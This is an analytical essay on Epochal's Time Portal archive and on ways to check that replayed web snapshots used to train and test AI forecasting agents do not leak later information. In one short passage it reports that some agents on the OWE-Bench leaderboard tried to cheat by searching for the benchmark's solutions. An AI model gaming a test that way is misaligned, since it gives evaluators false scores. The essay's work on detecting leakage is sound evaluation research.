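Epochal says the archive runs from 1996 to 2026, tracks over 7 trillion URLs and holds over 1 trillion pages. It says its crawler can fetch over 10 billion pages a day. In its launch post on X, the company instead wrote "trillions of pages", which fits the URL count better than the page count.

A crawler can track an address without having a copy of the page, because it learns of the address as soon as it sees a link, and the link may be broken. Many addresses also lead to the same page, because websites add codes to them to record where a visitor came from. *xAI华人联创创业：要让AI预测未来，先造个“时光机”出来* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 that draws on Epochal's engineering blog, describes the trillion pages as "usable". If each page has its own address, about one in seven tracked addresses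 has a usable page.

It is also unclear whether the trillion refers to pages or versions of pages. 硅星人 reports that the great majority of pages in the index have one version and about 1% have five or more. If that 1% averaged 10 versions and all other pages had one, the overall average would be 1.09 versions per page, and the two counts would be nearly equal. But if the 1% averaged 1,000 versions, which a busy front page can reach in two days, a trillion versions would cover only about 91 billion pages.

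The best-known public archives count captures. The Wayback Machine reached a trillion in October 2025 (Gray, 2025, *1 trillion pages archived by Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*), a total that includes repeat captures of the same page, according to Filmmaker Magazine. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives away web pages in bulk, puts its collection at over 300 billion pages. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) gives a more exact total of 339 billion captures.

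| Archive | Reported size | What the figure counts | Earliest pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | Over 1 trillion | "Usable" pages, possibly including several versions of one page | 1996 |
| Wayback Machine | 1 trillion in October 2025 | Captures, including repeats | 1996 |
| Common Crawl | 339 billion in September 2026 | Captures, including repeats | 2008 |

If Epochal's count of a trillion pages excludes unchanged copies, its archive holds more distinct text than the Wayback Machine did when it reached the same count. Assembling that much in 90 days would be remarkable.

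The crawler could account for much of the archive. Ten billion pages a day is about 116,000 a second, and 硅星人 says this is more than ten times what the Wayback Machine saves daily. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.16 billion pages over two weeks, or about 154 million a day. Epochal's rate is plausible for a well-funded company. The engineer Andrew Chan fetched 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours for $462. At the same cost per page, fetching 10 billion would cost about $4,600 a day, though storing and indexing them would add a great deal.

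Such a crawler would fetch 900 billion pages if it ran at full speed for all 90 days. Epochal's probably took some time to reach that speed, and many of its visits must have found nothing new. But a page fetched in autumn 2026 is of no use for a replay set in 2014, so the total is a poor measure of how well the archive covers any given year. A customer would need the number of captures from each year to judge that.

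### Keeping the history of a page

Epochal stores a new version of a page only when its content has really changed, an approach that 网易's *xAI创始成员张国栋新公司亮相，他们用万亿网页造了一台AI“时光机”* (2026) compares to video compression. Keeping every copy would take a lot of storage. Pages in Common Crawl's October crawl average about 190 kilobytes before compression, and ten billion pages of that size would add 1.9 petabytes (1.9 million gigabytes) a day.

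In one day, the crawler fetched one busy address 2,082 times, or about every 41 seconds, and found 690 real changes. The archive did not need a new version for the other 1,392 fetches. (硅星人 gives the interval as 48 seconds, but that would make only 1,800 fetches a day.)

Web pages can change in ways that don't matter to a reader. For example, a rotating set of pictures can make one page appear to have nearly 10,000 versions in a day. Epochal therefore keeps at most one version of a page per minute, or 1,440 a day. A forecasting agent loses very little information from this limit, except on pages such as live price tables, where several real changes can happen within a minute.

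The archive must also record when a page disappears. When an address starts returning a 404 error, meaning that the page no longer exists, Epochal adds a marker called a tombstone, and requests dated after it return nothing. Without the tombstone, an agent replaying 2020 could open a product page deleted in 2012 and conclude that the product was still on sale. But the crawler can't detect a deletion until its next visit, so the archive may continue to show a rarely visited page for dates months after its deletion.

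Databases that keep past versions commonly give each one a start time and an end time. If a newspaper's front page has a version from 11:40 and a new one appears at 11:52, the database must add the new version and also fill in the end time on the old record. A page that changes 690 times a day requires 690 of these updates to old records.

Epochal's design is append-only, meaning the system adds new records and never rewrites old ones. Each version has only a start time and ends when the next version begins. If the front page changes again at 12:01 and an agent asks for it as of noon, the system returns the 11:52 version, because that version has the latest start time that isn't after noon. With the start times in order, a computer can find the right one among a million versions in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the list.

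Searching by content is harder. Suppose the 11:40 version mentioned a rumour that the editors removed at 11:52. A search for the rumour as of noon matches the old text, but that record doesn't show that a newer version had replaced it. The search engine has to check for a later version before it returns the page. An append-only history can therefore add work to an agent's searches, even though it saves the crawler work when writing. 网易 reports that Epochal built a time index on Lance, a data storage format, so that a search can find the versions current at a given moment without scanning the whole archive.

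An append-only history also makes experiments easier to repeat, since later crawls don't alter earlier records, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. If Epochal acquires another collection of 2014 captures next spring, a replay set in 2014 will have more pages to draw on than it has today. Trainers comparing two agents should therefore run them at about the same time.

### How MinHash finds copies

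Storing only changed versions removes repeats at one address, but the same article often appears at many different ones. Newspapers republish a news agency's report under their own headlines and bylines. Without a way to recognise these copies, an agent might get ten search results containing the same report and mistake them for ten independent pieces of evidence.

A trillion pages make about 5 × 10²³ pairs, which is too many to compare. Epochal uses MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a short fingerprint. A computer can estimate how much text two pages share by comparing their fingerprints.

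MinHash treats a page as a set of overlapping word sequences. Take these two sentences, divided into sequences of three words:

- "The bank left rates unchanged today" gives *the bank left*, *bank left rates*, *left rates unchanged* and *rates unchanged today*.
- "The bank left rates unchanged on Thursday" gives *the bank left*, *bank left rates*, *left rates unchanged*, *rates unchanged on* and *unchanged on Thursday*.

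The sentences have three sequences in common and six different sequences between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number in common divided by the number of different sequences in total, here 3/6 = 0.5. For any two sets *A* and *B*,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

To make the fingerprint, a computer applies a hash function, which turns each word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The computer then keeps only the smallest number from each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.

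The example shows why. Each of its six sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number of the six. If that sequence is one of the three that both sentences contain, its number is the minimum for both, so the minimums agree. If only one sentence contains it, the other sentence's minimum is larger. The minimums therefore agree with a probability of 3/6, which is the Jaccard similarity. The same argument works for any two sets, provided that no two different sequences get the same number, which is very rare when the numbers are long enough.

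One minimum gives only a yes or a no, so the computer repeats the process with many different hash functions. With *k* of them, the share of minimums that agree is an estimate of the similarity *J*, and its standard error is

√(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*).

With 128 hash functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/128) ≈ 0.035, so about two-thirds of estimates would fall between 0.765 and 0.835. An archive that merged all pairs with an estimate of at least 0.8 would wrongly merge fewer than 1 in 100 pairs whose true similarity is 0.7. It would merge about half of the pairs whose true similarity is exactly 0.8. If each minimum takes four bytes, the whole fingerprint takes 512 bytes, compared with 190 kilobytes for an average page. The 128 hash functions and the 0.8 threshold are illustrative, since the published accounts of Time Portal give neither figure.

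Ordinary MinHash is adequate for web pages, which rarely contain more than a few thousand word sequences. *HyperMinHash* (Weber, 2017) compresses the stored numbers further to handle much larger sets. With 64 kilobytes of memory, it can estimate a similarity of 0.01 to within about 10% for sets of about 10¹⁹ items, while ordinary MinHash can do so only for sets of up to 10¹⁰.

Even with short fingerprints, there are too many pairs to compare. A common solution is to split the 128 minimums into, for example, 16 groups of eight, and compare two pages only if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 passes this test about 95% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁶ ≈ 0.95. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 passes about once in a thousand times. The computer can find matching groups by sorting them, so it skips most of the pairs.

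Epochal rewrote its fingerprinting code in Rust and reports that each processor core now runs it about ten times as fast. The speed matters because the crawler may bring in 116,000 pages a second.

### When two near-copies differ in the one word that matters

MinHash measures how much text two pages share. For a forecasting question, the answer may be a single word.

A 500-word report on a football match might contain 496 different five-word sequences. Changing a score in the middle of the text, written as one word such as "2–1", changes five of them. The old and new reports share 491 of the 501 sequences found in either, a similarity of 0.98. With 128 hash functions, their fingerprints would be identical about 7.5% of the time, so even a rule that merged only pages with identical fingerprints would sometimes merge the two reports.

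Suppose a news agency sends out the report at 16:30 with the score at 1–1 and sends it again at 17:00 with the final score of 2–1. One newspaper publishes the early text and another the later one. An archive that merged the two pages could then go wrong in several ways:

- If it kept the later text with the earlier time, an agent with a replay date of 16:45 would read the final score before the match had ended.
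- If it kept only the later page with its correct time, that agent would find no report at all.
- If it kept only the earlier page, an agent forecasting the league title the next day would have the wrong score.

This risk is an inference from how MinHash works, not a reported fault in Time Portal. An archive can avoid it by keeping the text and time of every copy and hiding duplicates only when it shows search results. For each replay date, it would then choose among the copies that existed by then.

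Epochal has dealt with at least one case, that of companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which repeat long passages from one quarter to the next while the financial figures change. According to 硅星人, Epochal tells these reports apart by their unique filing numbers so that it doesn't accidentally delete financial data. Match reports, opinion polls and weather bulletins have no such numbers.

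The same difficulty arises with versions of a single page. Software that ignores rotating pictures must still detect when an unemployment rate changes from 4.1% to 4.2%. A customer can test this by choosing pages on which one important figure changed at a known time, then fetching each page as it stood shortly before and shortly after the change.

### One index for thirty years

A search index lists which pages contain which words or have which vectors. 硅星人 reports that Epochal set three requirements for its index. A search of 1999 must be as fast as a search of 2026, so old pages can't sit in slower, cheaper storage. One index must serve every date. Random variation must not change the order of results.

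A single index can store a page that never changes once, with the date on which it first appeared. If each year had its own index, a page that has stayed online unchanged since 2003 would need 24 copies by 2026.

Yearly indexes, however, automatically avoid one form of ranking leakage, because an index that contains only pages up to 2019 can't count words from 2021. With a single index, the search engine has to exclude later text from its word counts. Removing random variation from the rankings doesn't prevent this leakage, since later events can influence a fixed order too.

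量子位 reports that the single index made queries about twice as fast as Epochal's original design. Like the tenfold gain in fingerprinting, this speedup is relative to an unspecified baseline. Someone planning a training run with hundreds of thousands of searches would also need to know how long one search takes and how many can run at once.

### What the archive covers

Constantin applies Epochal's claim of minute-by-minute history only to busy sites. The version counts fit this, since news front pages, financial headlines and market boards are among the 1% of pages with at least five versions.

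Elsewhere, a page may have only one version because it never changed or because the crawler saved it only once. A count of versions doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to a forecaster. A 2009 news article that nobody edited is as good in a 2015 replay as it was on the day of publication, but a company's list of directors saved once in 2009 may be badly out of date by 2015, and the agent might not detect this.

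Under the fetch rule, a page that a crawler saves once a month can be almost a month out of date. Suppose the crawler saves a ministry's page on the first of each month and the ministry announces on 3 June that it will delay a new tax. An agent with a replay date of 30 June reads the copy saved on 1 June and may forecast that the tax will begin on time. A person forecasting on 30 June would have seen the announcement. The agent might still learn of the delay from a newspaper, which is one reason gaps do less harm on widely reported subjects.

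Coverage also depends on what the customer pays for. 硅星人 reports that a new free account comes with 100 searches or page fetches and one hour in the sandbox, and that Epochal offers full coverage of the archive only to enterprise customers. If a developer finds few useful pages with a free account, the account's limits may be the reason. Epochal also permits model training only under an enterprise contract, so a free account is suitable for trying the service but not for training a forecaster.

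### Where the old pages came from

Epochal was founded in 2026, so it can't have crawled the web in 1996. Constantin notes that Epochal hasn't said how it gathered the archive or whether the pages are licensed.

Common Crawl, whose collection anyone can download, could have supplied some of the pages. But its 339 billion captures are only about a third of a trillion, and many are repeats that Epochal's system would drop. Its earliest captures are also about 18 years old, so pages from 1996 to 2007 must have another source. The Internet Archive is an obvious candidate because it has by far the best-known collection from those years, but that isn't evidence that Epochal used it. National libraries also have archives, and Epochal may have bought a private collection from a search or data company.

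Epochal could also have fetched old articles in 2026 and filed them under their printed publication dates, which would bring back the main weakness of date filters. According to its published description, the fetch tool selects pages by capture time, which is evidence against this. A customer can check by fetching old articles from sites that show current headlines in a sidebar. If a page dated 2014 has headlines from 2026 in its sidebar, it was captured long after the date on its label.

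Knowing where the pages came from would make their dates easier to verify. Project Timestamper has recorded digital fingerprints of all 339 billion Common Crawl captures on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to alter. The record proves that each capture existed in its exact present form by 26 September 2026, though not that a capture labelled 2012 dates from 2012. For a question that opened on or after 26 September 2026, the record guarantees that none of these captures contains information from after the question opened. If Epochal identified the captures it took from Common Crawl, a customer could check any of them in a few seconds.

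Licensing also affects customers, because Epochal sells permission to train models but can pass on only the rights it has. The Internet Archive's terms of use, for example, grant access to its collections for scholarship and research only. A publisher might also persuade Epochal or a court to remove its articles, and customers could then no longer reproduce an agent's earlier scores on the same evidence.

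### Publishers that block web archives

Many publishers no longer want archives to save their pages. By May 2026, more than 340 local news outlets in the US were blocking the Internet Archive. Filmmaker Magazine links such restrictions to crawlers collecting training data for language models, and reports that Reddit began blocking the Wayback Machine in the summer of 2025. A site can use a file called robots.txt to request that crawlers stay away, though not all crawlers comply, or it can refuse their requests.

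Publishers mainly worry that an archive lets AI companies get around publishers' restrictions. A newspaper that charges for its articles, or blocks AI crawlers from its site, gains little if the same articles are available in the Wayback Machine. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its users' posts from archived copies. Publishers also complain about the load on their servers, and the Internet Archive agrees that AI companies' aggressive, anonymous bots are a problem for news sites.

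Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, considers publishers' fears about it understandable but unfounded. He says it is built for human readers and that the Internet Archive limits the rate of requests, filters them and watches for signs of scraping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues that blocking the Archive won't stop AI companies but will erase part of the historical record. The EFF thinks publishers should settle disputes about AI training with AI companies in court instead of blocking a library.

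Graham's safeguards can slow bulk copying but can't prevent it entirely, and Reddit's complaint suggests that some copying has happened. The EFF's argument about the historical record is stronger, because nobody can capture a page after it has gone. The End of Term Web Archive, which saves US government websites when a presidential term ends, has provided evidence that millions of pages disappeared abruptly.

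The dispute has also reached lawmakers. The Internet Archive joined the EFF and other groups in asking New York's governor to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, arguing that a measure against harmful bots would also hurt useful ones. Time Portal may harden publishers' attitudes because it sells AI developers access to old web pages, which is close to what publishers fear, even if none of its pages came from the Internet Archive.

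### What the gaps do to a replay

A block normally stops new captures but leaves old ones in place, unless the publisher also asks the archive to remove them. Blocks therefore mainly affect recent dates, the dates needed for a clean test of a current model. For example, the archive may have a local paper's pages from 2015, when the model already knows what happened, but not from 2026.

The gaps are also uneven. National and international news appears in many places, so an agent can usually find another report. For a county election, one local paper may be the only source. Suppose the archive lacks that paper, which reported that the favourite had stopped campaigning. A live forecaster who read it might give the favourite a 20% chance, while an agent in the replay might give 80%. If the favourite loses, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64, so the replay makes the agent look much worse than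 it would be with access to the live web.

If local papers are missing from replays, an agent that searches for them during training finds nothing and may learn to stop looking. It would then neglect them on live questions, where they might be the best evidence available.

Epochal's own crawler began work in 2026 and could fill some of the gaps from then on, if publishers allow it. A site that blocks the Internet Archive because of AI has at least as much reason to block an AI company. Before relying on a set of replays, a trainer can list the outlets a forecaster would have read for each question and request their pages from Time Portal as of the replay date. If most of the pages are missing, the trainer should drop the question or score it separately.

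## Checking that a replay matches a live forecast

The most direct check is to have an agent forecast open questions on the live web, wait for the outcomes, and then replay the same questions. If the replay is faithful, the agent should do about as well on each question as it did live, and make the same mistakes. We can't judge how much gaps in the replay matter from a list of missing pages, because an agent may reach the same forecast from other sources.

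### Epochal's test on 347 questions

Epochal ran this check with 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. According to 量子位, agents first answered the questions on the live web while they were still open, and Epochal recorded the error on each. A few weeks later, when the outcomes were known, one group of agents answered the same questions using Time Portal, another used the web as it was by then, and a third had no web access. 雷峰网 adds that Epochal set Time Portal to the time when the agents gave their original answers.

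| Rerun | Correlation with the live run | Size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | 0.98 | No average reported |
| Today's web | 0.16 | Almost zero |
| No web | 0.49 | Clearly larger than live |

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. With 347 independent questions, a correlation of 0.98 would typically vary by less than 0.01 by chance, so the differences in the table are too large to be due to luck.

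The two extra conditions make the test much more informative because each imitates one way a replay can fail. If Time Portal let through many later pages, its results would be closer to those from today's web, where agents looked up the answers. If the archive lacked most of the evidence, they would be closer to the results with no web. Time Portal's 0.98 is far from both. Agents with no web still reached 0.49, presumably because some questions are easy and others hard whatever the agent reads.

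The choice of questions is one weakness of the test, because an agent on the live web could have copied the market price from a question's own page on Kalshi or Polymarket. If Time Portal had a capture of that page from about the same time, the agent would copy nearly the same number in the replay. The correlation would then be high even if the archive lacked every newspaper the agent might otherwise have read. Accounts of the test don't mention whether Epochal blocked the two exchanges' websites. A customer repeating the test should block them and any news sites that quote their prices.

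### Forecasts or forecast errors

Press accounts differ on what Epochal correlated. Constantin writes that the replayed forecasts had a 0.98 correlation with the originals, while 量子位 and 雷峰网 both write that the 0.98 correlation was between the forecast errors.

The result for today's web suggests that the two Chinese outlets are right that Epochal correlated errors rather than forecasts. The agents that searched today's web had almost no error, so their forecasts were close to 1 when the event happened and close to 0 when it didn't. If Epochal had correlated forecasts, the figure of 0.16 would therefore show how well the live agents' forecasts tracked the outcomes, and those agents would be almost useless. For a well-calibrated forecaster, meaning one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a correlation of *r* with the outcomes lowers the Brier score by a fraction *r*² compared with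 giving every question the same average probability. With *r* = 0.16, the improvement is 2.6%. Agents that could read the news on 347 market questions should have done much better. A correlation of 0.16 between errors is unsurprising, because errors of almost zero leave little to correlate.

Epochal's definition of an error also matters, but none of the three accounts gives it. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with its sign, then unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. For example, two agents that guess independently at random between 0.4 and 0.6 would both be about 0.5 too low on every event that happens and about 0.5 too high on every event that doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors would correlate at 0.99. The agents without web access are a partial safeguard, because they faced the same questions and outcomes but reached a correlation of only 0.49.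 Absolute errors, which ignore the sign, avoid the problem.

### How much a live agent varies

The same agent can give different forecasts for the same question on the same afternoon. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may word its searches differently, open different pages and forecast a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.55. Even a perfect replay therefore can't match a live run more closely than a second live run would.

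Suppose an agent's error on each question has a stable part, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and a random part that varies from run to run. The table gives the expected correlation between a live run and a perfect replay.

| Standard deviation of the random part | One live run and one replay | Average of ten live runs and average of ten replays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
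| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

On these assumptions, a single pair of runs could reach 0.98 only if the agent's random variation were below about 0.04. If Epochal averaged ten runs on each side, the variation could be as high as 0.11. 量子位, 雷峰网 and Constantin don't report the number of runs, how closely two live runs agreed, or the name of the model.

The agreement between two live runs made at the same time is therefore a better target for customers than 0.98. Someone who tests a more variable agent with one run per question might get 0.86 even if the archive works perfectly.

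A customer can also correct for the variation. If two live runs correlate at *R*₁ and two replays at *R*₂, the highest correlation to expect between a live run and a replay is √(*R*₁*R*₂). Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum estimates how closely the stable parts agree. For example, if two live runs correlate at 0.90, two replays at 0.88, and a live run and a replay at 0.87, the corrected figure is

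0.87/√(0.90 × 0.88) ≈ 0.98.

The replay in this example is about as good as it could be. If the correlation between the live run and the replay were only 0.70, the corrected figure would be 0.79, and the customer should look for missing or late pages.

The uncorrected figure for Epochal's agents was already 0.98, so by the same reasoning both the live runs and the replays must have been very repeatable, either through averaging or because the agents hardly varied. An agent that copied a market price would also be very repeatable.

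### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation measures whether two sets of errors rise and fall together. It doesn't measure whether one set is consistently smaller. Suppose an agent's live errors on three questions were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. In one replay, a small leak reduces each error by 0.05, and in another, a larger leak halves each error. Both replays' errors have a correlation of 1 with the live errors.

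| Run | Errors | Brier score | Correlation with live | Concordance with live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.117 | – | – |
| Replay with each error 0.05 lower | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.089 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Replay with each error halved | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.48 |

Both replays have a perfect correlation with the live run, but the agent's Brier score improves by about a quarter in one and by three-quarters in the other. The last column is the concordance correlation, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for checking whether two measurements agree. It equals 1 only if the numbers themselves are the same. For two sets of errors with means *m*₁ and *m*₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and ordinary correlation *r*, it is

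2*r**s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²).

It falls when the averages differ or one set is more spread out. But it is still 0.96 for the smaller leak, so a trainer should also compare the two Brier scores directly. The 0.028 gain in that example is about as large as the difference between competing forecasting agents.

A replay passes only if its average Brier score matches the live forecast's and its errors fall on the same questions. Comparing the averages alone isn't enough, because missing pages make an agent worse on some questions and leaks make it better on others, and the two effects can cancel out.

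A high correlation across a large set of questions can also hide a few serious leaks. Suppose the errors in both runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and nearly the same average. With a correlation of 0.98, a question's live and replay errors can still typically differ by about 0.05. If 338 of the 347 questions matched exactly, the remaining nine could each differ by 0.3. If leaks lowered the errors on those nine from 0.5 to 0.2, the overall Brier score would improve by only 0.005. This would distort a test only slightly, but during training the agent would get its largest unearned rewards on those nine questions.

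The trainer should therefore list the questions on which the agent did much better in the replay than in the live run, and read the pages it opened for each question. Some of these differences will be random. Reading the pages for 20 questions takes an afternoon and can reveal a leak that no overall figure would show.

### Recent questions and old ones

Epochal replayed its questions after only a few weeks, so the outcomes were probably too recent for the model to have learned them in training. Its memory is therefore unlikely to have affected the results.

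But the test provides little evidence about replays of 1998 or 2010. Epochal's own crawler was probably already running when the agents gave their live forecasts, so it could save news pages minute by minute. For 1998, the archive has only other people's captures, which may be sparse, so a replay could match a live forecast much less closely.

A few weeks also leave little time for ranking leakage to develop, since an obscure councillor is unlikely to become a famous governor in a month. An index with no protection against ranking leakage could pass the 347-question test and still, in a replay set ten years ago, favour people who became famous later.

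The full test is impossible for old dates such as 2010, because nobody can now run a live agent then. A trainer can still check whether more information leaks in as a date gets older, by saving the record of a live run and replaying its questions every year with the same model. In 2028, a replay of autumn 2026 will have to keep out two years of later events. If the agent's errors have become smaller, later information is reaching it. The model has to stay the same because a newer one might have learned the outcomes in training. A model with downloadable weights is the safest choice, since no company can withdraw it.

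### How OWE-Bench's researchers checked their snapshot

Other services also give agents access to the web as of a past date, and tests of those services show what can be checked without a live run. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed results. The benchmark, from the company Mercor, consists of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents may search the web as it stood on 1 October 2026, before the tasks were published, so they can look up methods but can't find solutions to the tasks. The paper's reference list identifies the service as Exa Snapshot, from the search company Exa.

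Cole and colleagues set the cutoff on every request and never show it to the agent. The search tools run outside the agent's sandbox, which has no network connection. If the service has no stored copy of a page from before the cutoff, it doesn't fetch the live page.

The simplest test looked for 1,100 objects created after their cutoffs, and the service returned none of them. This is good evidence that it returns fewer than about 0.3% of such objects. The paper doesn't specify what the objects were, but its other tests concern research papers and software packages. The test can't detect new text on an old page, because the page itself was created before the cutoff.

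An audit found late or undatable content in 3 of 300 research-paper search sessions (1%) and 1 of 300 code-library search sessions (0.3%). With so few cases, the true rates could be as high as about 3% and 2%. They could also be lower than measured, since the undatable content may have predated the replay date.

That is far better than the date filters that El Lahib and colleagues examined, which let later information through on about a third of pages. The comparison somewhat overstates the snapshot's advantage, because research papers and code libraries probably change less often than news pages, and the researchers may have applied different standards. A forecasting agent also searches many times, so the risk accumulates. If it ran ten sessions per question, each with a 1% risk of meeting late or undatable content, it would meet such content on almost 10% of questions.

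Some agents tried to cheat by searching for the benchmark's solutions, which provided another test, more demanding than a list of ordinary queries. Cole and colleagues reviewed all 2,912 attempts on their leaderboard and found that none of these searches had returned task material.

The snapshot did less well on ranking. In a matched-pair test, a researcher takes two papers or packages that were similar at the cutoff, only one of which later became prominent, and checks which one the search engine favours. The snapshot slightly favoured the later successes, about as much as live search does, so removing late pages did not measurably reduce ranking leakage. The paper doesn't give the size of the effect, and it cites Exa's own documentation beside the result, so Exa may have run the test. Epochal should publish the same test for Time Portal, which wasn't tested here but also serves every date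 from one index.

Detecting a slight preference takes many pairs. Without ranking leakage, the member of each pair that later succeeded should rank first about half the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 55% could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, and 55% starts to look like a real effect.

### Comparing an agent with the market

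Cole and colleagues also tested a model's forecasts on 150 resolved Polymarket questions, comparing its Brier score with that of the market price at each question's cutoff. The model's score matched the market's with the snapshot and was 0.052 better than the market's with only a publication-date filter.

A model that easily beats the market in a replay may forecast better than the traders, or its search may have returned news from after the forecast date. Here the same model beat the market only with the leakier search, which suggests the second explanation. The figure is close to the gain of 0.055 estimated earlier from El Lahib and colleagues' results, but the questions and models differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

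With 150 questions, the test can detect a large leak but not a small one. If the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.18 across questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.015, and the gain of 0.052 is about 3.5 standard errors. A leak that improved the score by 0.01 would go unnoticed.

Matching the market's score doesn't prove that a replay is free of leaks. A weak forecaster that would otherwise score 0.03 worse than the market could match it if leaks improved its score by 0.03, and an agent that copied an archived market price would match it automatically.

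Beating the market also does not prove that a replay leaks. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee collected 15,000 forecasts from 10 models on 150 US-regulated markets, at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. Models did best soon after a market opened, when traders had little information. Claude's Brier score was then about 17% lower than the market's. Shortly before closing, every model's score was more than 1.7 times the market's. Shastri and colleagues attribute the change to the growing amount of information available.

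So a trainer should note how far each market was from closing. An agent that beats a thinly traded market on its opening day may have read more than the few traders did. If it also beats prices by a wide margin on the final day, when agents without leaked information tend to do badly, leakage is a much more likely explanation.

A comparison with today's web is easier to run but less conclusive. Perplexity, an AI search company, tested its own dated-search service, Time Machine, on Polymarket questions. AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026) reports a score of 0.94 with live web access and 0.77 with Time Machine, and says Perplexity's automated checks found leakage below 0.5%. The drop shows that the service hides a good deal of useful information, but not whether an agent would have scored 0.77 before the outcomes were known. That agent might have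 scored 0.70, if remaining leaks raised the Time Machine score, or 0.80, if missing evidence lowered it. Epochal's test can distinguish these cases because it started with a live run.

### The tests in order

A trainer can run these tests from the cheapest to the most expensive, and stop to fix any fault before going on.

1. Search for about 1,000 pages that first appeared after the replay date, and request them by address. The replay fails if it returns any of them.
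2. Fetch pages as they stood just before and just after a known change in an important figure. A new figure that appears too early is a leak. An old figure that persists means that captures are too rare or that the archive has merged two versions.
3. Run 300 ordinary searches and read the full text of the results, including sidebars. Late content in more than about 1% of searches is a bad sign, and a single page that gives away an answer is worth tracing to its cause.
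4. Test for ranking leakage with 400 matched pairs of people, papers or products. If the one that later became famous comes first in 55% of pairs or more, the order of results probably leaks.
5. Give one agent the same resolved questions with no web, with the replay and with today's web. A replay score close to that of today's web suggests leakage. A score no better than with no web means that the archive lacks the evidence or that the agent can't use it.
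6. Compare the agent's replay score with market prices, separately for young markets and for those about to close. A large lead over prices just before closing suggests leakage.
7. Run the agent twice on several hundred open questions, with the exchanges' own pages blocked, and replay them twice after they resolve. The replay fails if it agrees with the live runs clearly less than they agree with each other, or if its Brier score differs from theirs by more than chance would explain. A better score suggests leaks, and a worse one suggests missing pages.

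## Choosing among sources of past information

A trainer can give an agent past information in four ways. The first is to use a service such as Time Portal, which searches a broad archive of old web pages. A trainer can also record search results while a question is still open, build a frozen corpus of dated documents, or search today's web and have a language model remove anything too recent.

### Recording searches while questions are open

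The best-documented recordings come from *ForecastGym*, a benchmark released in November 2026. Its researchers chose 150 questions on Kalshi and Polymarket that would close within 14 days. From 14 September, they searched for evidence on each question every two days with four commercial search services: Serper (which returns Google's results), Tavily, Parallel and Exa. They saved about 131,000 results in 614 "evidence states", each containing all the results for one question on one day. After the outcomes are known, an agent reads the states in order and makes a forecast at each.

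A search recorded on 20 September contains only material that was available on that day. A date filter takes the results of a later search and keeps those dated before a chosen day. It lets through pages that were rewritten after that day, and it loses pages that have no date. Only 37% of the recorded documents had a date. Recording also preserves the order of the results, which rules out ranking leakage.

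To test what happens when a trainer searches after the outcomes are known, the researchers reran two of the original queries for each of 60 questions once those questions had settled. A language model that was given the outcomes judged what the new results revealed about them, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made forecasts from the same results.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
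|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, rerun with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, rerun with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for recorded results is mostly not leakage. In some of those cases public information had nearly settled the question already, and in others the judging model made a mistake. Exa's filter hardly helped because it let through results without a date, which made up 61% of the total. (Exa Snapshot, the service in OWE-Bench, is a separate product.)

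The recordings also show how much the choice of search engine matters. About four in five of the addresses returned for a given question and day appeared in only one of the four services' results. With the model fixed, the Brier score ranged from 0.212 on Parallel's results to 0.255 on Serper's, a difference of 0.043. Four models that all read Tavily's results differed by only 0.027. But each range depends on one outlier. Without Serper the services differ by 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5 the models differ by 0.003. The models couldn't open pages and read only the text each service returned. That probably hurt Serper most, since the Google snippets it returns are short.

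An agent that practises on any replay, including one in Time Portal, may do worse on live forecasts than its practice scores suggest if it makes them with a different search engine.

The main weakness of recorded searches is that the agent can't run its own searches. In *ForecastGym*, a language model wrote up to four queries per question on each day, plus up to two follow-ups for each service. All the tested models did worse than the market. A model that examined the 111 states with the largest gaps attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misread evidence. Often another service had returned the missing fact, or the planned queries had not covered it. A live agent could have searched again. Recorded searches are good for comparing how models weigh the same evidence, but an agent can't use them to learn what to search for.

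The 14,377 search requests cost about $130, or less than a dollar per question. Time is a bigger constraint than money, because only 279 of the 6,754 candidate markets met the researchers' standards. At 279 questions every two weeks, collecting 10,000 for training would take more than 16 months, though looser standards could shorten that.

### Frozen corpora

A frozen corpus lets an agent choose its own searches, and a trainer can often build one after the event. The usual source is CC-News, Common Crawl's free and continuous collection of news pages, which records when the crawler saved each page.

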